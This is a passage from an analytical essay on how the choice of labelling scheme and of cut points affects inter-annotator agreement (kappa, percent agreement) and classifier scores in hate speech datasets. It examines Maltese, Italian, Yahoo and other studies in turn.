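There is good reason to suspect that they were, because the two groups used different definitions of hate speech. The Criminal Code also covers insults, so annotators in the binary group could count an insult as hate speech if they thought it was meant or likely to stir up hatred, whereas the scheme's rule never counts an insult alone.

The law also protects a broader range of groups than the rule covers. The passage Vella Muskat quotes from the Code lists political and other opinions alongside race, religion and sexual orientation. A member of the binary group might reasonably have labelled an attack on a party's supporters as hate speech. Under the rule, the same comment would be negative but aimed at a group the rule doesn't cover.

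The choice of comments probably made the rule easier to apply than it would be on ordinary data. On Cortese's scale, the cut point lies between point 2, deliberate insults, and point 3, incitement to hatred without violence. The sample included three comments that incited violence, which belong at point 4, and three that discriminated without incitement, which belong at points 1 and 2. None of the five types was non-violent incitement, so unless one of the ambiguous comments fit that description, the sample had no comments at point 3, the lowest point classed as hate speech.

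The binary group had no such gap, so they had to decide whether the three discriminatory comments were hateful enough, which is where differences between annotators' thresholds matter most. Assimakopoulos and colleagues cite a study by Salminen and others in which people rated comments from 1 to 4 for hatefulness and agreed more at the extremes than in the middle. A rule that places the middle comments in the negative class should therefore raise agreement on a sample like this one.

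Non-violent suggestions, such as sending migrants back, were common among the comments that met the rule in Vella Muskat's later test. Fleiss' kappa for the scheme's derived binary labels in that test was 0.406 in one group and 0.200 in the other, well below the pilot's corrected 0.58. The pilot's selection of comments may explain part of the drop, though the tests also differ in other ways.

### How much depends on two comments

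Each group had 12 annotators, which gives 66 pairs of labels per comment and 990 pairs across the 15 comments. The binary group agreed on 760 of its pairs and the graded group on 838.

If 12 annotators split six to six on a comment, 36 of their 66 pairs disagree. If they all agreed instead, there would be 36 more agreeing pairs, which would raise agreement by 3.6 percentage points. Two such comments would add 72 pairs, or 7.3 points, which is nearly the whole difference between the groups. If all the annotators labelled both comments "not hate speech", this would also account for 12 of the 16 positive labels by which the groups differ.

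This is only one possible pattern, but the design makes it plausible. Three of the comments were deliberately ambiguous, so an even split on one or two of them would not be surprising. Under the rule, annotators who read an ambiguous comment quite differently may still end up with the same negative label.

The number of annotators is also small. Each person is in 11 of the 66 pairs for every comment, or one sixth. If one member of a group disagreed with the other 11 on seven comments on which those 11 all agreed, there would be 77 disagreeing pairs. That would lower the group's agreement by 7.8 points, as much as the gap between the two groups.

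Assimakopoulos and colleagues do not report confidence intervals, which would help show whether the difference could be due to chance. James recommends them for this kind of comparison. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that researchers usually want to generalise beyond both the items and the people in a study, so an interval should allow for variation in both.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends bootstrapping for Fleiss' kappa. In the simplest version, a computer draws a random sample of 15 comments from the original 15, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. If the entire gain in percent agreement came from two comments, about 12% of the samples would contain neither, and their gain would be zero. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% of the samples at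 each end, so it would include zero.

The gain would be more convincing if it were spread evenly over the 15 comments, because then it would hardly matter which ones the computer drew. We can't tell from the published averages whether it was. A table of how many people in each group put each comment in the positive class would settle this with only 30 numbers.

Assimakopoulos and colleagues call the study preliminary and its results encouraging, and say they still need to estimate reliability on larger and more varied samples. Their conclusion that the scheme "appears" to improve agreement is reasonable if it refers to these annotators and comments.

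### Disagreements that the derived label hides

Assimakopoulos and colleagues report that the graded group agreed fairly well about a comment's attitude and target, but much less about how it expressed a negative attitude. They give no figures for the separate questions, so the 84.6% agreement on the final class could be much higher than agreement on the answers that produced it.

Annotators could tick any number of seven strategies, including none, which allows 128 combinations. For a negative comment about a minority, the rule puts the 96 combinations that contain a suggestion or threat in one class and the remaining 32 in the other. Suppose all 12 annotators thought a comment was negative about migrants, but six ticked only "insult" and six ticked only "stereotyping". Then 45% of the pairs of annotators would agree on the strategy, and all of them would agree on the derived binary label.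 The same would happen if six ticked only "suggestion" and six ticked only "threat".

Disagreements over the earlier questions can disappear in the same way. If one annotator finds a comment neutral and another finds it negative but aimed at politicians, both answers lead to "not hate speech". This may be useful if the aim is a stable binary label, but high agreement on that label does not show that annotators understood the comment the same way.

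Collapsing can also magnify disagreement. If all 12 annotators tick "insult" and six of them also tick "suggestion", they agree on six of the seven boxes, yet the derived binary label splits evenly. Low agreement on strategies would therefore have harmed the final result if it had mainly concerned suggestions and threats. Overall agreement was high, so most of the confusion may have been among the five milder strategies, or it may have affected only a few comments, but it is impossible to tell without figures for each strategy.

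In informal conversations after the pilot, participants said they had little experience of recognising these strategies. Some also found it hard to set aside their own opinions and felt tempted to mark a comment as negative when they disagreed with the commenter. This is a problem for a scheme that tries to keep annotators' views about minorities out of the answers, though it does not necessarily affect the derived binary label. An annotator hostile to migration might mark a friendly comment about migrants as negative, but that alone would not make it hate speech under the rule.

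Vella Muskat describes the pilot as evidence that the scheme is "more accurate" than a binary label, but the pilot measured only consistency. As James notes, agreement between annotators does not establish that their labels are valid. The collapsing rule, which treats any negative comment with a suggestion as hate speech, illustrates this. After studying the comments that met the rule, Vella Muskat called it a "flawed assumption". One counterexample urged people to take to the streets as the inhabitants of Lampedusa had done. Another agreed and said that the Maltese needed to "wake up". Both are hostile to asylum seekers and contain a suggestion, but in Vella Muskat's view they do not necessarily stir up hatred or violence.

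Vella Muskat found only two suggestions as mild as these in the collection, and argued that calls to deport asylum seekers should still count as incitement because of the cruelty they imply. More generally, the rule can mislabel a comment even when annotators agree perfectly on whether it contains a suggestion.

### Other explanations for the higher agreement

The scheme may have raised agreement by giving annotators clearer questions. "Does this comment contain a threat?" is more specific than "Is this hate speech?", and Assimakopoulos and colleagues think agreement rises when annotators consider separate aspects of a text. The pilot's results fit this explanation, but three other differences between the groups could have produced some or all of the gain.

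The two groups consisted of different people. Balancing age and gender helps, but it does not ensure that both groups had similar views on migration or similar thresholds for hate speech. Vella Muskat's later test shows roughly how much individuals matter. Among three people who used the scheme on the same comments, kappa was 0.492 for one pair and 0.298 for another, a gap almost twice the corrected difference between the two groups in the pilot. With 12 people in each group, individual differences should partly cancel out, though this cannot be checked from the pilot. Neither group labelled any comments by the other method, so there is no baseline for how well its members would have agreed anyway.

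The graded group probably also spent longer on each comment, since Vella Muskat reports that the scheme takes considerably more time than a binary label. Annotators who must name a target and look through seven strategies may read more carefully. Binary labels might also improve if annotators had to reread each comment before answering.

The narrower definition may also explain the gain in agreement. The binary group worked from a legal text, while the researchers applied their own rule to the graded group's answers. To separate the effect of the definition from that of the questions, they could have asked a third group for a direct yes-or-no label on whether each comment expresses a negative attitude towards a minority and contains a suggestion or threat. If that group had agreed as often as the graded group, the definition would explain the gain, and the separate questions would be unnecessary.

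An easier check would use the existing answers. The researchers could move the cut point down to include some insults and stereotyping, then compare kappa at a prevalence close to the binary group's 33%. If the lead disappeared, the original cut point would be the likely cause. If it remained, the case for the questions would be stronger, although the groups would still contain different people.

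Assimakopoulos and colleagues propose a different follow-up, in which annotators answer the detailed questions and then say directly whether the comment is hate speech. This would show whether close analysis helps people make the binary judgement themselves, instead of having it derived from their answers by a rule. They also leave open whether the scheme would help people or software detect hate speech more reliably.

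## Italian Facebook comments: merging weak and strong hate into one class

In the Maltese pilot, different people gave the binary and the graded labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain in agreement came from merging the answers. For a corpus of Italian Facebook comments, researchers calculated agreement twice from the same labels. Fleiss' kappa was 0.19 with three levels of hate and 0.26 after they merged weak and strong hate into one class, so the entire rise came from the merging.

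### Five students and three levels

Del Vigna, Cimino and colleagues (2017), in *Hate me, hate me not*, wanted to train software to recognise hate speech in Italian. They gathered 17,567 comments from the public Facebook pages of newspapers, politicians, artists and groups, choosing pages they suspected would contain hateful content. Five undergraduates labelled comments as no hate, weak hate or strong hate. The researchers also sorted hateful comments by subject, such as religion, race, disability or politics.

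The two kappas come from the 1,687 comments that all five students labelled. Merging weak and strong hate moved agreement from "slight" to "fair" on the Landis and Koch bands. Both kappas are far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

Merging weak and strong hate is the obvious way to get a binary label from this scale, and nothing suggests that Del Vigna and colleagues did it to improve their agreement figures. But if one team had published the 0.19 and another the 0.26, a reader might well have concluded that the second team had better annotators or clearer instructions.

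### When merging raises kappa

Merging classes can raise or lower Cohen's kappa, although it never lowers percent agreement. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that in any nontrivial table with three or more classes, merging some pair of classes raises kappa and merging some other pair lowers it.

The proof is easiest to follow with the formula for kappa rearranged as a ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

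1 − κ = (1 − Po) / (1 − Pe)

The fraction's numerator, the observed disagreement, and its denominator, the expected disagreement, are both sums over pairs of classes. With three classes, each sum has one term for confusions between classes 1 and 2, one for 1 and 3, and one for 2 and 3. If a researcher merges two classes, confusions between them no longer count, so their term disappears from both sums and the other terms stay the same.

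Whether kappa rises therefore depends on how often annotators confused the two merged classes, relative to chance. Warrens takes the exact condition from a 1986 paper by Schouten. Kappa rises when

(pᵢⱼ + pⱼᵢ) / (aᵢbⱼ + aⱼbᵢ) > (1 − Po) / (1 − Pe)

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first annotator put in class i and the second in class j, while aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares that the first and second annotators put in class i. The left side is the confusion between the two classes divided by the confusion expected by chance. The right side is the same ratio for all the classes together, which is a weighted average of the ratios for the separate pairs. Unless every pair has the same ratio, at least one is above the average and at least one is below it. Merging a pair raises kappa if its ratio is above the average and lowers kappa if it is below.

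Warrens illustrates this with data from Cohen's original 1960 paper, in which 200 mothers and fathers each chose one of three personality types for their oldest child. Kappa was 0.492, so the parents disagreed 0.51 times as often as expected by chance. The middle columns below show the result of applying Schouten's condition to the published table.

| Types merged | Observed confusion | Expected confusion | Ratio | Kappa after merging |
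|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.308 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.524 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.560 |

Types 1 and 2 account for the most disagreements, yet merging them lowers kappa sharply. They were the two most common types, so chance alone would have produced many more confusions between them than the parents made. Merging types 2 and 3 raises kappa the most. This pair accounts for the fewest disagreements, but the parents told the two types apart barely better than chance.

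The effect can build up over several mergers. A five-class table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons has a kappa of 0.182. Merging classes one step at a time can raise kappa to 0.406 or lower it to −0.282.

The Italian figures are for Fleiss' kappa. Warrens later extended the theorem to several kappas for three or more annotators, but unlike Fleiss' kappa, these keep each annotator's label shares separate. The argument about pairs of classes also works for Fleiss' kappa, where the expected confusion between two classes is 2pᵢpⱼ and merging them removes it.

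### How well the students separated weak from strong hate

With three levels, the students disagreed 81% as often as chance would predict, and with two levels 74% as often. Given the condition, they must have confused weak with strong hate more than 81% as often as chance would predict.

How far above depends on how often the students used each level. In a later release of the corpus, 51% of the 4,000 comments were classed as hate speech. If half of the students' labels marked hate, split equally between "weak" and "strong", the students confused the two levels about 1.09 times as often as chance would predict. This ratio can exceed 1 because both labels tend to fall on the same comments, those that look hateful to most people. On the same assumptions, when two students both saw hate in a comment, they disagreed about its strength roughly 43% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen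 between the two levels by tossing a coin.

This rough estimate suggests that separating weak from strong hate added very little that the students could agree on. Merging the two classes raised kappa. Warrens notes that when this happens, annotators may find the classes easy to confuse, and a researcher could respond by defining them better instead of merging them.

If only strong hate had counted as hate speech, kappa could have risen or fallen, and the two published values are not enough to tell which. On the assumptions above, it would be about 0.14, below the original 0.19, if the students mistook strong hate for no hate as readily as they did weak hate. It would be about 0.30, above the published 0.26, if they made that mistake only half as often as chance would predict.

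### Two cut points, two results

Agreement between annotators can depend heavily on where a graded scale is split into two classes. Suppose two annotators rate 100 comments on a three-level scale of none, discriminatory and incitement.

| First annotator | Second: none | Second: discriminatory | Second: incitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Discriminatory | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Incitement | 0 | 8 | 14 |

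The annotators almost always agree on whether a comment is discriminatory at all, but often disagree on whether it goes as far as incitement. Three ways of counting the same labels give very different agreement values.

| How the levels are counted | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate levels | 82% | 0.67 |
| Any discrimination counts as hate speech | 98% | 0.96 |
| Only incitement counts as hate speech | 84% | 0.53 |

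If a direct yes-or-no question had given a kappa of 0.75, two researchers could correctly report opposite effects of the graded scheme. One who counted any discrimination as hate speech would find that the scheme raised kappa by 0.21, while one who counted only incitement would find that it lowered kappa by 0.22.

Researchers who choose the cut point after seeing the data can therefore choose the result. They can avoid this by fixing the cut point in advance, for a reason unrelated to agreement, or by reporting the results at every cut point. The Maltese team had such a reason because they based their derived binary label on what the law usually prohibits, but a single cut point still gives only one of the possible results. A study of Italian tweets has tested several cut points on a rating scale.

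Warrens's theorem covers merging any two classes, but on an ordered scale it makes no sense to merge "none" with "incitement" and leave "discriminatory" separate. The merger that lowers kappa may be one like this, in which case every sensible cut point raises kappa. This is fairly likely when annotators mostly confuse neighbouring levels, as they tend to on a severity scale.

Medical data that Warrens uses in several papers come close to this pattern. Two pathologists graded 118 tissue slides on a five-level scale from negative to invasive cancer, and their unweighted kappa was 0.498. Splitting the scale into two classes at each of the four possible cut points gives kappas of 0.781, 0.664, 0.459 and 0.655, so three of the four splits show higher agreement than the full scale. A collapsed scheme will therefore often have a higher kappa than the unweighted kappa of the graded original, whatever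 the quality of the labels.

### Linearly weighted kappa as an average over cut points

Linearly weighted kappa offers a way around the choice. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, builds on a result by Vanbelle and Albert to show that it combines the kappas at all the cut points. The weight of each cut point is 1 − Pe, the denominator of its own kappa. For the constructed example, this gives:

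(0.476 × 0.96 + 0.343 × 0.53) / (0.476 + 0.343) = 0.78

If two labels are three levels apart, exactly three cut points separate them. Counting a disagreement in proportion to its distance is therefore the same as counting it once at every cut point between the two labels.

Linearly weighted kappa is an average of the kappas at the cut points, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. For the pathologists it is 0.649. A researcher who looks for a collapsed label that "beats" the weighted kappa will therefore always find one that at least equals it.

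The average gives cut points different weights. A cut with few cases on one side gets a small weight because chance agreement is high there. In the pathologists' data, the cut that separates invasive cancer from everything else has a weight of 0.074, against 0.480 for the cut between the second and third levels. On a hate speech scale, the cut that isolates calls for violence would usually have little influence for the same reason, although it may matter most to a moderator or a court.

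### Merging under Randolph's kappa

Merging classes favours Randolph's kappa more than Cohen's. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) proves that there is always at least one merger that raises S, the two-annotator coefficient that Randolph extended. It also shows that if classes merge into groups of unequal size, as they must when three become two, the average S over all such mergers is higher than the original value.

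With three classes, S is 1 − 1.5D, where D is the share of items on which the annotators disagree. Merging two of the classes changes S to 1 − 2(D − d), where d is the share of items on which the annotators confused those two classes. The merger therefore raises S whenever d is more than a quarter of D, however common the classes are.

In Cohen's data on parents, every pair of types accounts for more than a quarter of the disagreements, so merging any pair raises S, from 0.55 to 0.64, 0.60 or 0.56. Merging types 1 and 2 raises S the most but lowers Cohen's kappa from 0.492 to 0.308. A study that merges labels and reports only Randolph's kappa is therefore likely to show an improvement even if annotators could tell the merged classes apart.

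### More reliable but less valid

Warrens warns against improving a scale by statistical criteria alone, because a merged scale may be more reliable but no longer appear to measure what the researcher wanted. This could happen with HateXplain, which has three classes.

Of the test posts that Muhumuza and colleagues analysed, about 41% had "normal" as their majority label, 31% "hate speech" and 28% "offensive". Given those shares, about 27% of all disagreements would be between "hate speech" and "offensive" by chance. Actually, 42.6% of the disputed posts involved only those two labels, so merging them would raise kappa. If the test posts are typical, merging would raise the dataset's reported agreement from 0.46 to roughly 0.58.

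The merged class would contain everything from crude jokes to dehumanising attacks. It might help a newspaper hide unpleasant comments, but it would be useless for measuring how much hate speech there is. Annotators would appear to agree more because they would no longer have to distinguish weak hate from strong hate, which is where they disagreed.

For a 2018 competition, the creators of the Italian corpus and a second team similarly reduced their different labelling schemes to a single yes-or-no label. *Overview of the EVALITA 2018 Hate Speech Detection Task* (2018) reports that the best system reached a macro F1 score of 0.83 on the Facebook comments (the average of its scores on the two classes, where 1 is perfect). The organisers acknowledge that the coarse labels probably contributed to the high scores. Competitors who received only the simplified files could not tell which comments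 had been labelled weakly hateful and which strongly hateful.

### A rating scale merged after low agreement

Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, asked crowdworkers to rate replies to hateful and false claims on four qualities. The options for each quality were "no attempt made", "very poor", "poor", "good" and "very good". Agreement was low, with an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.25. The researchers suspected that people were using the scale in different ways, so they merged "good" and "very good" into a positive class and the other three options into a non-positive one.

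| How well the reply ... | Kappa, five options | Kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|
| challenges the false claim | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| challenges the stereotype | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| promotes empathy for the group | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| discourages others from agreeing | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Overall | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Martone and colleagues take the overall rise in kappa as confirmation that part of the disagreement came from nuances of the scale. That is a reasonable reading for the question about stereotypes, where kappa tripled, but the same merger slightly lowered kappa on the question about the false claim. The rise alone is weak confirmation, because there is nearly always some merger that raises kappa, and they chose this one after seeing the low values. The agreement figures also come from only a few surveys that two people filled in.

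The merger also undid a change the researchers had made to the survey. In an early version, testers could not tell whether the lowest answer meant that a reply ignored the stereotype or addressed it badly, so the researchers added a separate option, "no attempt made". Combining the two answers again may explain much of the improvement on stereotypes. Some replies followed fact-checkers' guidelines and hardly addressed the stereotype, so one rater could have chosen "no attempt made" and another "very poor" while having much the same opinion of the reply. If so, merging the two answers made sense for these replies, although it lost the distinction between ignoring a stereotype and addressing it badly.

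*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) gives another example, from outside hate speech. Its annotators looked for enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. Collapsing three classes to two raised Krippendorff's alpha in every batch, and the gain was larger where agreement had been lower. One batch gained 0.006, from 0.753 to 0.759, while another gained 0.108. Who did the labelling mattered more than the number of classes. Alpha on the three-class task ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 under the same guidelines, mainly because the batches had different annotators.

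### Yahoo comments with coarse and fine labels

Researchers at Yahoo found a much larger gap in agreement between coarse and fine labels than the Italian team did, but merging classes was not the only difference in their comparison. In *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content* (Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues, 2016), three trained raters judged several thousand comments from Yahoo's news and finance pages. They first labelled each comment clean or abusive, then marked whether the abusive ones contained hate speech, derogatory language or profanity, with more than one choice allowed. The researchers then gave condensed guidelines to untrained crowdworkers, who earned two cents per comment.

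| | Clean or abusive: agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Type of abuse: agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters | 92.2% | 0.843 | 60.3% | 0.456 |
| Crowdworkers | 86.7% | 0.401 | 40.5% | 0.213 |

Both groups agreed far more often on the binary question. However, they answered it directly, before considering the type, whereas the Italian researchers derived their two classes from labels the students had already given. The binary question was also about abuse in general, so raters did not have to distinguish profanity from hate speech. Because several types could apply to one comment, two raters might both recognise hate speech in it and still disagree about whether it also contained profanity.

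On the binary labels, the crowdworkers' agreement was only 5.5 points lower than the trained raters', but their kappa was less than half as high. The likely reason is that the two groups used the labels in different proportions. Dividing 1 − Po by 1 − κ, as for the Maltese pilot, implies that about half of the trained raters' labels were "abusive", while the crowdworkers' labels split roughly 13% to 87%. Either the two groups saw different comments or they applied very different thresholds. With evenly split labels, the crowdworkers' 86.7% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.73.

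This also affects the comparison between coarse and fine labels. When raters moved to the finer question, kappa fell by 0.39 for the trained raters and only 0.19 for the crowdworkers, but percent agreement fell more for the crowdworkers, by 46 points against 32. The crowdworkers' binary kappa was already low because of the uneven labels, so it had less room to fall.

Some smaller comparisons found the same pattern as Yahoo's. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four annotators labelled 158 segments of Punjabi songs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.652 for the main toxicity label but 0.568 for severity. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) studied speech hostile to autistic people and found that a binary scale consistently gave the highest overall agreement.

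Mexican YouTube clips, each labelled by two people, are an exception. In *MexHat*, Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026) report a linearly weighted kappa of 0.416 for three classes: no negative content, offensive and hate speech. Kappa was higher, at 0.514, when they divided hate speech into three groups by target. Finer labels can raise kappa if annotators rarely confuse the new classes, and they can probably tell racism from sexism more easily than offence from hate.

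But that can explain little of this rise. Only 15% of the clips ended up in the hate speech class, so dividing it hardly changes chance agreement and could have raised an unweighted kappa by no more than a few hundredths. The weights are a more likely cause. Linear weights require ordered categories, but the categories for hatred of migrants, women and other groups have no order. If the researchers numbered the groups one after another, a disagreement between "offensive" and "hate speech" counted for more or less depending on the target's number. Or they may have calculated the finer kappa only on clips that annotators had marked as hate speech, in which case the two kappas describe different sets of clips.

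## Italian tweets labelled three ways: yes or no, a five-point scale and a ranking

A three-level scale, like the one used for the Italian Facebook corpus, can sensibly be divided into hate speech and the rest at only two points. In *Annotating Hate Speech*, Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers label 4,000 Italian tweets in three separate tasks, using a binary label, a five-point scale and a ranking. Seven cut points on the graded answers gave between 145 and 1,782 hateful tweets, compared with 635 for the binary label. The cut point also affected the scores of software trained on the resulting labels. Poletto and colleagues did not calculate agreement after reducing the graded answers to two classes, so their study cannot show whether grading made annotators more consistent.

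### The binary question and the scale

The tweets date from November and December and contain keywords about immigrants, Muslims or Roma. At least three people on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight labelled each tweet and had to ignore hostility towards any other group. All three tasks used the same general concept of hate speech, but only the binary task included a direct question about it.

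To be labelled "yes" in the binary task, a tweet had to address one of the three groups. It also had to incite, promote or justify hatred, violence or intolerance towards the group, or demean, dehumanise or threaten it. The instructions listed things that annotators should not count as hate speech even if they looked like it, including slurs, slander and blasphemy.

For the scale, annotators judged the opinion each tweet expressed:

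| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +1 | Positive |
| 0 | Neutral, ambiguous or unclear |
| −1 | Negative but polite and open to dialogue |
| −2 | Negative and insulting or aggressive |
| −3 | Open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination, or an attempt to attack or demean the group |

Baider and Gregoriou's later scale has the same levels. Poletto and colleagues avoided naming the levels with familiar terms such as "stereotype" and "abusive language", because they thought people would apply those terms by intuition.

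One tweet reads, in translation, "Migrants always get a seat and never pay." The researchers' own reference labels for it are "no" in the binary task and −1 on the five-point scale. A tweet recommending an article on the causes of immigration is also a "no" in the binary task, but the researchers placed it at 0 on the scale.

It is less clear where "yes" should begin on the scale. Poletto and colleagues give −2 to a tweet claiming that Roma "don't deserve to stay in a civilized country". An annotator in the binary task could reasonably answer "yes" because this demeans Roma. But the scale mentions demeaning a group only at −3, and the binary instructions exclude slurs, which an annotator using the scale would probably put at −2. The binary definition is therefore worded most like −3, although some tweets at −2 also seem to meet it.

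### Choosing the most and least hateful of four tweets

The third task used best-worst scaling, a method developed by the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere. Annotators saw four tweets at a time and picked the most hateful and the least hateful. These two choices determine the order within five of the six possible pairs. If A is the most hateful and D the least, only the order of B and C remains unknown.

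Each tweet appeared in four sets. Basile described how to build such sets in a 2019 blog post, *Best Worst Scaling And The Clock Of Gauss*. The method spreads the tweets evenly across the sets and never puts the same two together twice, so annotators compare each tweet with 12 others. For 4,000 tweets this takes about 4,000 sets, whereas comparing every pair would take nearly eight million judgements.

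A tweet's score is the share of times annotators picked it as the most hateful, minus the share of times they picked it as the least hateful, so scores run from −1 to 1. If three people judge each of the four sets that contain a tweet, there are 12 judgements. If they pick the tweet as most hateful five times and as least hateful once, its score is 5/12 − 1/12 = 0.33.

Ranking is attractive for hate speech because, unlike a rating scale, it does not depend on where each annotator thinks hate speech begins. Two people who disagree about that will still give the same answers if they order the tweets identically. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found that best-worst scaling gave more reliable scores than a rating scale for how positive or negative words and phrases are. That result encouraged Poletto and colleagues to try the method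 on hate speech.

The scores have the drawback of being only relative. Every judgement adds one "most hateful" and one "least hateful", so the scores average almost exactly zero however hateful the collection is. Even a collection of entirely friendly tweets would contain some with positive scores. So no score, including 0, marks the boundary of hate speech unless researchers separately establish what tweets with that score are like.

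### Full agreement on 70%, 25% and 40% of tweets

Figure Eight gave each result a "confidence" score, which reached the maximum of 1 for about 70% of tweets in the binary task, 25% on the scale and 40% in the ranking. Poletto and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable because the schemes differ.

They describe confidence as similar to kappa. But *How to Calculate a Confidence Score*, a help page from Appen, the company that took over the platform, defines it as the share of annotators who gave the winning answer, weighted by each annotator's trust score on the platform. Unlike kappa, it isn't corrected for chance. This definition fits the published results. If two of three equally trusted annotators agree, confidence is 0.67, and most of the tweets with confidence below 1 in the binary task were close to that value.

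A confidence of 1 therefore means that everyone gave the same answer, which is much less likely with five options than with two. Three people who all think a tweet is not hate speech will be unanimous in the binary task, but on the scale one might choose +1, another 0 and the third −1. The drop from 70% to 25% could have happened even if annotators agreed just as well about which tweets were hateful.

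Chance agreement is also higher in the binary task, which has fewer labels and mostly "no" answers, so the result is less impressive after correcting for chance. If exactly three people labelled each tweet, 70% unanimity means a percent agreement of 0.70 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.80. About 16% of tweets had a majority for "yes", so between 15% and 26% of the individual labels must have been "yes", depending on how the split votes fell. Fleiss' kappa is then between 0.23 and 0.48, which is "fair" to "moderate" on the Landis and Koch bands and well below Krippendorff's minimum.

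For the ranking, even a corrected figure would be hard to interpret. Kappa counts every disagreement as a fault, but if annotators disagree over which of two tweets is more hateful, the two are probably about equally hateful, and the disagreement gives them similar scores. When Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) ranked 6,000 Reddit comments by offensiveness in *Ruddit*, they therefore measured reliability by randomly dividing the judgements of each set into two halves, calculating scores from each half and correlating the results. The average correlation over 100 such splits was 0.88.

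The split-half correlation of 0.88 is between averages of many judgements, so it is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.88. Hada and colleagues collected 48 judgements per comment, 24 in each half. If the judgements are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates reliability to the number of judgements averaged, implies a correlation of only about 0.24 between single judgements. People can disagree a good deal over individual sets and still produce a stable ranking together. Poletto and colleagues report no split-half correlation, so their 40% cannot be compared with this result either.

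### Time and cost

Paying annotators cost almost the same for the binary task and the scale, but the scale took about twice as long to complete. The ranking took the longest and cost the most. Poletto and colleagues do not give amounts, but they point out that researchers may prefer the cheaper of two schemes that work about equally well.

In *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), four linguists looked for bias in messages of praise between colleagues, first by assigning categories and then by best-worst scaling. They spent about 25 seconds on each sentence when assigning categories and 60 seconds on each set of four sentences in best-worst scaling. For 107 sentences, this came to around 45 minutes per person with categories and 3.5 hours with best-worst scaling.

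### From 145 to 1,782 hateful tweets

To compare the schemes, Poletto and colleagues converted the scale and the ranking into two classes. For the scale, they averaged the annotators' ratings for each tweet and counted it as hate speech if the average was below a cutoff of −0.5, −1.0 or −1.5. They describe the choice of dividing line on the scale as arbitrary. For the ranking, they counted tweets with scores above a cutoff of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

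| Labels | Hateful tweets | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 635 | 15.9% |
| Scale, below −0.5 | 1,014 | 25.4% |
| Scale, below −1.0 | 409 | 10.3% |
| Scale, below −1.5 | 145 | 3.6% |
| Ranking, above 0 | 1,782 | 44.7% |
| Ranking, above 0.25 | 1,020 | 25.6% |
| Ranking, above 0.5 | 508 | 12.7% |
| Ranking, above 0.75 | 153 | 3.8% |

These counts come from the paper's table of classifier results. The paper's text gives different shares for the ranking, 40.5% at a cut point of 0 and 16.9% at 0.5. A consistent change in how the researchers treated tweets that scored exactly 0 or 0.5 cannot explain both differences, because the text's share is lower than the table's at 0 and higher at 0.5.

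The paper's description of the scale results is also hard to match with the table. According to the text, half the tweets were negative but polite, 20% were "somewhat abusive" and under 3% were open incitement, so the last two groups make up about 23%. In the table, 25.4% of tweets averaged below −0.5 and 10.3% below −1.0, so the cutoff for the "abusive" group must have been between −1.0 and −0.5. Many tweets in that group would then have averaged closer to "negative but polite" than to "insulting or aggressive".

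The binary task labelled 635 tweets as hateful. Getting that many from the scale requires a cut point between −0.5 and −1.0, around the level for polite criticism. Poletto and colleagues suggest that annotators overuse "yes" in a binary task because they have no milder option. This is plausible, since the scale level closest to the binary definition is −3, and even a cut at −1.5 left only 145 tweets.

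However, averaging could produce much of the same gap. In the binary task, a tweet counted as hate speech if two of three annotators voted yes. Suppose that, on the five-point scale, two annotators rate a tweet −2 because they find it abusive, and the third rates it 0 because the meaning is unclear. The average is −1.33, so the tweet is not hate speech at a cut point of −1.5, even though two of the three ratings are below that level. Averages tend towards the middle when annotators disagree, so a strict cut point excludes disputed tweets as well as mild ones.

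Poletto and colleagues could have separated the two effects by applying the cut point to each person's rating before taking a majority vote. This would also have given agreement figures for the derived binary labels, as Del Vigna and colleagues calculated for the Facebook comments. It would help to check how the 635 tweets were rated on the scale. If most of them averaged around −1, annotators in the binary task probably did say "yes" to mild hostility. The published totals do not show whether the different schemes selected the same tweets.

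### Classifier scores at different class sizes

Poletto and colleagues assumed that better labels would make better training data. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on sequences of one to four words from the tweets. In each of ten rounds, they trained it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth.

They report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of tweets the classifier marks as hateful that are labelled hateful, and recall is the share of tweets labelled hateful that the classifier marks as hateful. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

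Macro F1 was 0.627 for the binary labels, at best 0.644 for the ranking and at best 0.594 for the scale. Poletto and colleagues conclude that ranking is the best way to obtain a stable dataset and that the scale performs worst. Rahman and colleagues, however, cite the study as finding that the rating scale was better than the other two schemes.

The difficulty is that F1 depends on how many tweets are hateful. Consider a classifier that ignores the text and calls every tweet hateful. It finds all the hateful tweets, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share of hateful tweets, p. On the hateful class it therefore scores:

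F1 = 2p / (1 + p)
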